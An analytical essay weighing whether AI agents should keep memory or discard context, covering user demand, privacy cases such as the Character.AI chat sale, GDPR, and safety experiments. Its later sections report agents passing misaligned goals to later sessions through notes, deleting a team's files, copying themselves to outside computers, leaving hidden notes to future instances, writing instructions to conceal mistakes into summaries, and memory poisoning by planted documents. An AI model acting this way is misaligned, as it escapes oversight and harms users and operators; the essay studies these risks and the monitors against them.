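The number of people who use any of these agents measures the appeal of the whole product. Muse is free for most people, and shopping is one of its main uses. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to ask the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Other users connect Muse to their email or calendar. Memory may make these tasks more convenient, but many people might use an agent that buys things and answers email even if it forgot them every night.

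Meta could isolate the demand for memory by turning it off for a random group of users and seeing whether they came back less often. Suppose 25% of users normally return each day. By a standard calculation, Meta would need about 30,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 24%. A service with 10 million accounts could easily run that test, but it would be far larger than any of the academic experiments above.

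Company statements are a poor substitute for such a test because the companies are selling the product. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that Dots "learn what matters to you", and the company advertised ChatGPT's memory upgrade in April 2025 as a way for users to repeat themselves less. Zuckerberg told investors in October that Muse had achieved product-market fit, meaning that it satisfies real demand. He cited figures on daily use and purchases, which don't separate demand for memory from demand for Muse's other features.

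### What people say they want

In interviews, people often want an assistant to remember them, but many also want some control over what it brings up. All 14 participants in *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) wanted a chatbot to store earlier conversations in some form. One said it was more convenient to build on what they had already told it, but would not want it to know much of what they were going through. Another sometimes deleted ChatGPT conversations out of embarrassment.

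Participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), who built their own support chatbots, disagreed about how much the chatbots should remember. Six wanted a comprehensive record because it would give their conversations more continuity and depth. Others preferred that the chatbot forget selectively. One participant, after venting negative emotions, did not want the chatbot to raise similar topics next time.

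*AI Never Forgets* reports interviews with 20 ChatGPT users, who thought memory could help build a relationship, but most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT had stored about them. People may therefore answer differently depending on whether a survey describes memory in general or shows them their own stored memories.

None of these studies can show how common each preference is. Measuring that would take a representative survey that described specific trade-offs, such as having to repeat information in exchange for an assistant that forgets it. Good surveys of this kind are hard to find. Sellers of memory software publish statistics about demand, but these deserve little weight unless the underlying study is available.

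### Work assistants, personal agents and companions

Demand for memory probably depends on what people use an assistant for. At work, memory mainly saves them from repeating themselves. The best evidence here comes from GitHub's A/B tests, in which the share of code review comments that developers rated positively rose by only two percentage points with memory. That gain is too small to suggest that many developers would abandon the tool if it had no memory.

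Workers can also avoid much of the repetition without persistent memory. Vonk, whose readers complain about having to explain who they are in every chat, lists two alternatives: standing instructions that apply to every conversation, and project folders with their own instructions and files. A lawyer who kept a case file in such a folder could start a new session every morning without explaining the case again. An ephemeral-context design could offer both, though someone has to write the instructions and keep them up to date.

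A personal agent may need memory to do its job. OpenAI's examples for Dots include watching for apartments that match the user's budget and noticing that a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. An agent that started from nothing each morning would show the user the same apartments again. But it doesn't need to remember everything. For the apartment search, it needs the user's requirements and a list of the apartments it has already shown. It could find what the user paid for the television in an emailed receipt.

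*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, separates memories that an agent can retrieve from other lasting records, such as lists of unfinished commitments and the conditions that should prompt the agent to act. A company could keep the second kind of record until each job ended and discard the agent's other conclusions. Users would probably notice the loss mainly when the agent forgot small preferences, such as which airline they avoid, unless they had written those down.

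Continuity is a large part of what companions offer. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) found that companions and assistants use the same memory mechanisms, but assistants mostly keep what they need to go on helping, while companions more often keep a history of the relationship. One companion, Miru, builds up impressions of the user's habits and emotional triggers, and records how the user responds when it starts a conversation.

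Participants in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) associated returning to earlier conversations with a companion and repeated resetting with a tool. They judged a voice companion for older adults from scenarios about a fictional user, rather than from living with it themselves. In *PAIR* (2026), people talked to a companion over several days, and twelve said it forgot things. One had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day. Nine participants said their corrections did not last, or that they eventually stopped making them.

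Even companion users sometimes want to start a conversation without carrying over earlier ones. One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) opened a new conversation to keep an earlier personal issue out of a new task, and wanted the companion to ask before it used a memory. Another preferred an editable memory store where they could mark entries as wrong or out of date. A companion could meet both requests without discarding all its memories.

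The null results in the large experiments may not apply to users of companion chatbots. Kirk and colleagues recruited a representative sample of the public, and most of those people had not chosen to form a relationship with a chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year would probably lose more from a reset than a paid participant would after a few weeks.

Companies cannot always tell which kind of user they are serving. In a survey Kirk and colleagues conducted before their experiment, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companionship products. If a company removed memory from a general assistant because office workers would hardly miss it, people who confide in the assistant might miss it a great deal.

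## Do privacy concerns create demand for assistants that forget?

People who hardly notice whether an assistant remembers them may still object to a company keeping what they said. If enough of them avoid products with memory, a company could sell forgetting as a feature. Interviews show that people worry about stored memory, but there is much less evidence that this worry changes which assistant they use.

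### What people think an assistant remembers

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students and all aged 19–27, about ChatGPT's memory. Several believed that it lasted only until the end of a conversation. The researchers warn that people who believe this are more likely to reveal sensitive information. Others thought that their chats became training data and might eventually reach strangers. One participant was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all.

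Privacy worries changed what these people typed. Some withheld bank details, home addresses or unpublished research, and one erased identifying details before pasting text into the chat. Some didn't want the assistant to have memory at all, including one who said, "I hope the LLM's executions are mutually independent." Another often started from scratch, which the researchers count as a protective strategy, but that person's main complaint was that the model kept rewriting code to meet an outdated requirement.

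The participants also saw benefits in memory, such as not having to re-enter everything during a long assignment, and those who wanted a companion often cared more about closeness than privacy. Participants asked for control over memory more often than for an assistant without memory. Their suggestions included a deletion timer, a private window like a web browser's and a chance to approve each memory before the assistant saved it. Companion users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* had similar wishes. One had been attached to the same role-play character for six or seven years and still talked about inspecting, changing or deleting its memories.

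These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and such small groups can't show how common each response is.

### What assistants actually keep

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Wu and colleagues, analysed ChatGPT data that 80 regular users had obtained from OpenAI through their right of access under European law and donated to research. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of them. About 28% of the 2,050 memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Of those 65 users, 91% had at least one memory containing personal data and 54% had at least one in a protected category. About half of the memories described the user's state of mind, such as loneliness or a fear of failure.

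OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked it to, but users had asked for only about 4% of the memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* contrasts this figure with OpenAI's assurance to users that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were worded differently. They also used a language model to identify personal data, and it agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time. The figures are therefore approximate, but errors of that size would not remove the gap between the policy and what ChatGPT stored.

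Many of these people may have kept using ChatGPT without knowing about the storage, so their continued use doesn't show that they accepted it. People willing to donate their chats to researchers are also probably less worried about privacy than most. Some did want the feature, since 25 of the 80 had asked ChatGPT at least once to update its memory.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether users can see and delete what assistants remember. They invented two people, described them with 83 kinds of personal detail, and had them chat with five assistants in June and July 2026. They then compared what each assistant's memory settings displayed with what the assistant revealed when asked directly about each detail. The table shows results for chats that never asked the assistant to remember anything. The last two columns give the leakage rate, which is how often the assistant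 disclosed a detail when asked about it directly.

| Assistant | Details shown in settings | Details revealed by direct questions | Leakage with memory on | Leakage after deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

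When asked directly, the assistants revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the details than their settings displayed. After the researchers deleted everything they could, all five assistants still disclosed something in at least one test. ChatGPT's disclosures included health problems and drug use.

The researchers gave their invented people unusual details that an assistant could not easily guess. Guessing probably doesn't explain Copilot's 23.8% rate after deletion, because the rate was only 1.9% in a second set of chats. The difference suggests that Copilot's deletion worked in the second set but not in the first. With only two invented people, a single failed deletion can change the results a lot. In the second set, users pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this", and the share of details Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Someone could therefore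 create memories just by asking for a summary of an email containing such a phrase.

One student Zhang and colleagues interviewed doubted that deleting a memory removed it from the company's database. The audit can't determine whether it does, because an assistant may stop using information that the company still has. But the audit shows that people often can't see what an assistant remembers, and they can hardly switch products over something they can't see. The lack of visible demand for forgetting is therefore weak evidence that people don't care.

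### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters for weeks or months, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had stored every exchange on its servers. This archive became the main asset left for creditors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. It also included location data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026).

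Some users had good reason to expect privacy. Character.AI had told them in its policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. In an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, Jones (2026) writes that when two consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

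The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. Its owners had set it up one day before Character.AI selected it. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further user consent. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats.

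Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million for the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that this is a sale of data to a data buyer and says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and the associated data will not move. This meets one of the states' demands, though the company doesn't attribute the exclusion to their objection. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

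Even if the brand, apps and models were worth nothing, the price works out to about $1.70 for each US account not registered to a minor. A bankruptcy sale may fetch less than the archive is worth, but many users might have paid more than $1.70 to have their chats erased, while others would have paid to keep them. Someone attached to a character may want it to remember years of conversation but not want anyone to buy the record.

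The case shows that governments will act over stored chats. It is weaker evidence about customers, because the objections came from officials. If many users had left or deleted their chats when the sale became public, that would be direct evidence that privacy worries change behaviour, but figures are hard to find. The case could also affect future demand, since people now have a concrete example of what can happen to an archive when its owner fails.

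### Who chooses not to have data kept?

Some organizations ask for zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps neither the input nor the output after processing a request. They may want to protect source code, client files or unpublished plans as well as personal data. Bolin explained that these customers are one reason Codex resends the whole conversation at every step.

OpenAI evidently considers this demand large enough to influence how it builds a major product. Its size is unclear because figures on how many organizations use zero retention, or what they pay or give up for it, are hard to find. These customers may not want an agent that forgets. The harness on a programmer's computer can store the full conversation and supply it again the next day, so the customer can keep a very long memory even when the provider retains nothing.

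Evidence about individuals is just as limited. Jarin and colleagues reviewed seven assistants with long-term memory and found it on by default in all but Mistral's. If many people chose assistants for their privacy, more companies might leave memory off by default and advertise that. But a company may also keep memory on because it expects to benefit from the data, or because most users never change the setting.

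A provider could test demand more directly by showing a random group of users everything it had stored about them, then checking whether they turned memory off or left the service more often than a control group. This would separate people who accept memory from people who don't know what it contains. It would also show whether people who complain about memory in interviews give it up.

### What the law requires

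In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies may keep personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Three of its rules matter most for an assistant's memory:

- Storage limitation, in Article 5, allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. The regulation sets no number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to justify it.
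- The right to erasure, in Article 17, lets a person have their data deleted without undue delay in certain circumstances. These include the company no longer needing the data, or the person withdrawing the consent on which its use depended. There are exceptions, for example when the company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.
- Article 9 forbids the use of health data and other specially protected categories unless a specific condition applies, such as explicit consent. This makes it harder to justify an assistant that saves a user's medical history without asking.

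None of these rules requires an assistant to forget at the end of each session. If a user turns on memory for help with a year-long project, the company can argue that keeping relevant notes for a year is necessary for that purpose. Notes about someone who stopped using the service years ago are much harder to defend. The law therefore pushes companies toward expiry dates, consent and working delete buttons rather than assistants that forget after every session.

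Deletion can be difficult in practice. According to Ding and colleagues, many systems treat it as a change to what the agent can retrieve, while copies survive elsewhere. Suppose a user tells an assistant about an illness, and the assistant later writes a summary that mentions shorter working hours because of it. If the user deletes the original message, the summary remains. Erasing information that a model has absorbed into its weights is harder. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator acknowledges that this may require retraining or deleting the model. Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators require "functional deletion", after which the assistant can no longer retrieve the information or use it in any output.

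Legal duties can give companies a reason to use short-lived text memories rather than learning that changes the weights, because a company can find and erase a text file. Safety researchers prefer readable memory for a similar reason.

### Forgetting for privacy and forgetting for safety

A provider has to avoid keeping information about people to protect their privacy, whereas the safety benefit described at the start requires a developer to stop the agent's conclusions in one session from influencing the next. Deleting everything achieves both goals, but a design can easily achieve one without the other.

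For example, the repository agent's note that a named programmer dislikes renamed variables is personal data, so the programmer could have a right to have it erased. The agent's conclusion that automated scripts count as users contains nothing about any person. A privacy filter would therefore delete the harmless note and keep the conclusion that changed the agent's goals.

Where the memory is stored matters too, as the table shows.

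| Design | Provider keeps personal data | Agent carries conclusions forward |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on the provider's servers | Yes | Yes |
| Memory on the user's device, with zero retention by the provider | No | Yes |
| Fresh sessions, with chat logs on the provider's servers | Yes | No |
| Fresh sessions, with zero retention by the provider | No | No |

When memory is kept on the user's device, the harness saves notes there and adds the relevant ones to each request. The provider's model reads the notes and replies, and the provider then deletes the request. The provider still sees the notes briefly, unless the model also runs on the device. If Character.AI had worked this way, its characters could have remembered people for years without creating an archive that could be auctioned. Jarin and colleagues suggest a partial version, in which highly sensitive memories stay on the device and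 the assistant shares only a disguised form of them.

This design changes little for safety. The agent still reads its old conclusions at the start of each session, and they can shift its goals just as they could if they were stored on a server. Problems may even be harder to detect, because a provider that keeps nothing can't search many customers' past sessions for the same harmful note. Encryption, as in Codex's compaction, makes detection harder still, because the user can't read what the agent carries forward either.

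An assistant that forgets between sessions still leaves users' privacy at risk if the company stores the logs. Character.AI could have started every conversation with a character that remembered nothing, and still had millions of private chats on its servers to sell. Developers also have a safety reason to keep logs, which could help them investigate misbehaviour. But if a developer trained later models on the logs, the weights could carry some of the old content into new sessions.

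Ding and colleagues explain why resets simplify safety in a way that deleting personal data does not. If an agent starts every task from the same state, a developer only has to check the current instructions and the actions the agent may take. If old notes can influence an action, the developer also has to know where they came from and whether they are still valid, even if they describe a server rather than a patient. Privacy and safety concerns do coincide when personal memories surface in unrelated conversations, a problem that Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured in *PersistBench*.

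Someone who worries about a company reading or selling their chats could be satisfied with memory stored on their own device, which preserves continuity between sessions. Only customers who want no record anywhere, or who would rather have no memory than manage one, would choose an assistant without memory for privacy reasons alone.

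## How much safety does discarding context buy, and can it be had for less?

For the team in the earlier example, starting every session fresh costs a few dollars a week in tokens and lowers the success rate on coding tasks by perhaps one or two percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. Researchers have measured several kinds of harm from an agent's memory, most of them far more ordinary than a hidden goal.

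### Violations that increase as memory grows

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, asked whether an agent becomes less safe as it accumulates harmless history, with no attacker involved. A rising count of violations over time doesn't show that memory is the cause. When the researchers ran an email assistant on 20 months of messages from Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse, violations accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails themselves became more frequent and more sensitive.

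They therefore kept the requests fixed and changed only the memory:

1. They replayed the first part of a history to build up the agent's memory.
2. They froze the memory and gave the agent a fixed set of 40 requests, saving nothing from them.
3. The same model answered the same requests with no memory.
4. They repeated this with longer and longer histories, in steps of 200 interactions.

A violation counted as caused by memory only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. The violation rate is the share of the fixed requests that met all three conditions.

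The researchers tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each. In one failure they describe, two authorized emails offered severance pay of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to a colleague. The memory system summarized these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had approved.

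In the invented workplaces, the violation rate rose to about 30–50% with designs that search the whole history for related material, but stayed at around 10–20% with a short buffer of only the most recent interactions. Rates were lower on the Enron emails, but the designs ranked in the same order. Shuffling the history did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. Designs that often retrieve summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieve the original text.

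The researchers chose difficult requests, each of which had led to a violation with at least one memory design in a pilot run, so these percentages do not estimate how often a deployed agent would cause harm. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

The language model that judged the responses was also too strict. A human reviewer checked 855 pairs of responses and agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory. The judge missed none, so the published rates are upper limits. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors inflate every rate equally and can't create a false trend. This is not quite certain, because one common error was to treat a person's own data as somebody else's, and an agent with a longer memory has more of that data to retrieve.

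A second experiment searched for the exact text of leaked credentials instead of relying on the judge. The researchers put fake credentials in the files of OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a user's computer, and checked whether any appeared in the agent's responses, files or logs. Each of 20 tests included a workflow note that the agent had written earlier. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine conversation to the agent's memory. Agents exposed credentials more often as their memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 tests) and 30% on SecLaw (six of 20). No agent pointed out the problem. The added text contained nothing harmful, so deleting only suspicious notes would not have helped.

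### Personal details in the wrong place

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues measured two other effects of memory. One is leakage between domains, when a memory about one part of someone's life affects an answer about another. The other is sycophancy, when the model agrees with a belief in the user's memory instead of answering objectively. They gave 18 models 200 tests of each kind and 100 tests in which the model should use a memory. The table shows failure rates for five of the models.

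| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memory missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |

The median failure rate across the 18 models was 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. These figures come from a stress test in which an automated search looked for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail. A model failed a leakage or sycophancy test if any one of its three responses failed. When the researchers swapped in memories from other tests, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original level, so the specific memories caused most of it. Turning memory off reduced sycophancy substantially but did not eliminate it.

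Claude Opus 4.5 almost never missed a useful memory, yet leaked much less than most of the other models. Developers can therefore reduce leakage without making a model ignore what it remembers. Sycophancy was high even in the best model, and discarding memory would reduce it more than it would reduce leakage.

These were chat assistants, which can give bad advice but can't act on it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant memories affect models that operate software. In one of their 105 scenarios, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels. When it later has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive".

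The researchers counted how many of the important settings changed from the value the model chose without memory to a worse one. They compared memories that reveal a trait, such as impatience or thrift, with neutral memories of similar length:

drift = share of settings made worse by trait memories − share made worse by neutral memories

Across eight models, trait memories made 38–83% of the settings worse, while neutral memories made 5–12% worse. The researchers had revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible, so these figures are also a worst case. When they gave the agent memories written for a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original drift and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

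They also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having the vulnerable kind of settings. In a sample of 50 flagged tools, they induced drift in 42.

Tool-drift resembles the value change Herd described, because a preference from one part of life becomes a general rule for the agent's work. Measurements of Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity support this reading. The trait memories pushed that activity in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or cheap, and when the researchers pushed it back, the model chose the correct value in 49 of 66 cases. Widely used memory systems can make the problem worse by storing the preference without the situation it came from. But the drift appears as soon as the memories are present, and the experiment doesn't show it growing over time or the agent defending it.

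### Planted memories and lost rules

An attacker can also write to an agent's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) shows that a document, web page or other outside material can cause an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The memory can lie dormant and affect several later conversations. A reset limits such an attack to the session where it happens, provided nothing from that session reaches the next. This is the clearest security benefit of discarding context, because it works even if the user doesn't notice the attack.

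But forgetting can remove the instructions that keep an agent safe. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule during a conversation, such as never to email anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of other work, the user asked for something the rule forbade. The table shows how often seven models broke the rule, averaged over nine tasks.

| What the agent had in its context | Rule broken |
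|---|---:|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary made by compaction | 30% |
| The summary with the rule added back word for word | 0% |

Agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the summary kept it. Compaction raised violations of rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing somebody's social security number, by only 6 points, because models learn those norms in training and the conversation doesn't have to restate them.

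Chen used very short summaries to force a choice about what to keep. Agents broke the rule 7% of the time with 300-word summaries and 28% of the time with 15-word summaries. After four rounds of compaction, the rate reached 78%.

A complete reset deletes everything said in the conversation, so an agent whose rule existed only there would be in the situation shown in the table's first row. A programmer in the company's repository who tells the agent never to touch the live database would lose that protection overnight. Restoring the rules takes little context. In this experiment they took up only about 47 tokens, and agents that got them back after compaction still completed 99% of permitted actions. Rules in a system message that the harness preserves did not decay. A company that discards context should therefore load its safety rules from a fixed file at the start of every session. This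 would protect it better than relying on summaries, as long as people remember to put their rules in the file.

### Can a misaligned goal survive in memory?

The experiments so far have measured leaks, drift, errors and lost rules. None has shown a stable misaligned goal forming in an agent's memory, the danger that led safety researchers to propose discarding context.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustrative example of how repeated summarizing could turn a user's mild preference into a strong one. It also describes, as a concept, how biases accumulated in memory could move an agent away from its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but many still drifted after the researchers conditioned them on earlier context.

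The most direct test is in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026). Das, Tay and colleagues studied whether an agent with a misaligned goal can pass it on to a later session that has no such goal. In one scenario, a system prompt leads the agent to see a project's wiki folder as a security risk that should be deleted. The user's task only allows it to read files, so it writes a note in its memory instead. The next session has an ordinary system prompt and the routine task of saving a new version of the code. The agent reads the note, finds the folder and deletes it, along with the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

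Across 20 such scenarios and ten models, the later agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal explicitly. It did so in 18% of runs when the prompt described only what the agent valued, without a goal or any instruction to save one. Individual models ranged from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first session used a neutral prompt, the later agent never carried out the goal.

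The researchers then put up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two. In five of the eight cases where these sessions added many notes of their own, the goal remained about as effective as at the start. It faded in the other three, which involved the most harmful goals. In one of those three, an agent in an intervening session wrote a warning that the old note was malicious. An agent with memory can therefore sometimes correct itself, though an agent that forgets everything would have no old note to correct.

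Replacing the model does not reliably remove the goal. In a scenario about copying itself to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in one of eight runs when it worked from its own notes, and in five when it worked from notes written by the weaker GPT-5 Mini. A company could reduce this risk by clearing an agent's memory whenever it changes the model.

This experiment shows that memory can carry a misaligned goal, but not that such goals arise on their own. The researchers created the misalignment with prompts, ran an automated search for prompts that worked, and arranged an opportunity for the later agent to act. The result supports half of Mallen's argument about memetic spread, that notes can transmit a disposition to copies that lack it, but does not show how often the first copy would have such a disposition.

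Das and colleagues also collect incidents in which nobody had set out to produce this behaviour. An early version of Claude left hidden notes to future instances. OpenAI found models writing unauthorized instructions into their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute reported misaligned goals that lasted through compaction during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had used a software registry as a message board, where later agents read and built on earlier agents' notes. These cases make the danger less speculative than when Mallen and Herd wrote in 2025, but they come from tests and single sessions, not from agents that kept memory over months of ordinary use.

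### What cheaper measures achieve

A company doesn't have to choose between keeping everything and discarding everything. The table compares full discard with five partial measures.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discard | Harm that depends on earlier sessions | Harm within a session, and anything in files that survive | Relearning, and lost requests and rules |
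| Expiry dates | Old notes that the agent no longer uses | Recent notes and those in regular use | Facts needed only rarely |
| Checking before use | Outdated or false facts | True facts in the wrong place, preferences and goals | Extra steps for each check |
| Filtering at retrieval | Many irrelevant memories | Most sycophancy, and notes that seem relevant | Useful memories, and false alarms |
| Reviewing notes before saving | Openly harmful notes | Harmful notes that look like ordinary policy | A second model reads every note |
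| Occasional wipes | Anything older than the last wipe | Whatever has built up since, or was saved elsewhere | Relearning after each wipe |

Discarding all of an agent's context is hard when files must survive between sessions, as they must in a code repository. Das and colleagues removed their agents' memory tools but kept the files, and in 74% of sessions the misaligned agent wrote its goal to a file instead. Most later agents never opened the file. Across the same 156 combinations of scenario and model, later agents carried out the goal in 11% of runs without memory and 71% with it, so removing memory prevented about 85% of the transmission. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers did not search for new prompts suited to an agent without memory.

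A less effective measure was to have Claude Opus 4.8 review each note before the agent saved it, which reduced the rate from 71% to 34%. The reviewer was better at stopping clearly harmful goals, such as hiding actions from an audit, than at stopping goals that were wrong only in context. For example, a note that calls a folder risky looks like a sensible precaution to a reviewer that sees only the note.

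Expiry dates would do little against such notes. Some goals survived 100 sessions, which the team in the earlier example would run in two weeks at 50 sessions a week. That is half of GitHub's 28-day limit, so a note would not expire in that time even if using it did not restart the timer. Expiry could work better against ordinary leaks. The closest test is the short buffer used by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, which prevented the rise in violations by limiting how much the agent remembered, but also discarded all older information.

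Checking a memory before use works well for facts that an agent can look up. In Ren and Zhang's phone experiments, it prevented nearly all payments to the wrong person, and each success cost less than with no memory. But an accuracy check would not stop an agent from mentioning one patient's diagnosis to another, because the diagnosis is true. An agent also can't disprove a conclusion such as "automated scripts count as users" by checking the code.

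Filtering has the best headline figures. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines a request and the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught 97.0% of the violations caused by memory in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. The harness could then drop the suspect memories, answer without any, or ask for verification, so memory would be discarded only for requests the monitor flags.

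The monitor also raised many false alarms. The paper gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught (recall, R) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision, P). Rearranging the definition gives

P = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1)

The monitor's F1 scores were 0.692 in the medical practice and 0.573 in the registrar's office, which means about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct. These percentages are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs. The researchers also scored the monitor against the over-strict judge, so even fewer alarms may have concerned real violations. They measured the monitor's predictions but not the quality of the agent's answers after the monitor intervened.

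In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that let through only memories similar in meaning to the question. Its strictest setting cut average leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models missed useful memories in 97% of the tests that needed them, up from 20%. A filter that strict discards nearly everything, and the company still has to run a memory system. When a language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell only to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed, while missed memories rose from 19% to 27%.

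Dabas and colleagues found a similar trade-off. A filter removed every misleading memory from their own scenarios, which clearly separated personal life from work. In 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept only 61% of the relevant ones. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories had almost no downside, but GPT-5.4 still made 33% of settings worse with it, down from 50% without it and well above the 7% with neutral memories.

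Another possibility is to keep the memory and check the agent's actions. Das and colleagues suggest that a harness check, before a consequential step, whether the current task justifies it. A request to save a new version of the code does not justify deleting a folder, even if the agent finds a recommendation to do so in an old note. They did not test this, and there is little research on such controls. In a survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found much more on storing and retrieving what agents know than on governing, repairing or removing it.

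Occasional wipes may offer the best balance for ordinary harm. The investor Tunguz recommends ending an assistant's session every midnight, after saving lasting preferences to a file. In his example, a user with a cold in March asks the assistant to cancel that week's morning meetings, and the assistant still avoids mornings in November. He offers no data, but a rough calculation suggests why wipes could work, assuming that violations caused by memory rise in proportion to the number of past sessions in memory. At 50 sessions a week, an agent wiped once a year has an average of about 1,300 past sessions in memory, and one wiped every week has about 25, so the weekly wipe would cut these violations by 98%.

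The agent would lose much less than 98% of the benefit of memory. Li, Xu and colleagues found that agents already repeated about half as many calls in their second and third tasks as they did after five or more. This suggests that agents learn much of what is worth remembering about a repository in the first few tasks, so an agent wiped on Sunday night could regain much of it by Monday evening.

A wipe protects less against a misaligned goal, which could form on Monday and take effect on Tuesday. A person also needs to read the file of saved preferences, because it is the only part of memory that remains after every wipe and it holds the kind of personal detail that caused sycophancy and tool-drift.

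## Will commercial pressure drive out designs that discard context?

Even a weekly wipe makes an agent slightly less useful, and a company that accepts this loss for the sake of safety has to compete with companies that don't. The argument that competition will eliminate ephemeral-context designs has five premises:

1. Memory makes an agent more valuable.
2. Buyers notice the difference.
3. Rivals supply agents with memory.
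4. Most of the safety benefit of forgetting goes to people other than the company that pays for it.
5. No rule makes every company accept the same loss.

If all five premises are true, a company that discards context loses customers and gets little in return. The evidence is strong for the third and mixed for the first two.

### Is memory worth more to buyers, and do they notice it?

Estimates of memory's value depend heavily on who measures it. In GitHub's own test, developers merged seven percentage points more of the agent's code changes when it had memory, while the coding benchmarks suggest a gain of one or two points. Sellers report much larger gains. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the retailer Rakuten cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. That figure comes from a page promoting the product and deserves little weight without the underlying data.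 The same page says that Netflix's agents remember corrections people make mid-conversation, so staff don't have to update the instructions by hand. This benefit is easier to believe, because a fresh session has no other way to recover such corrections.

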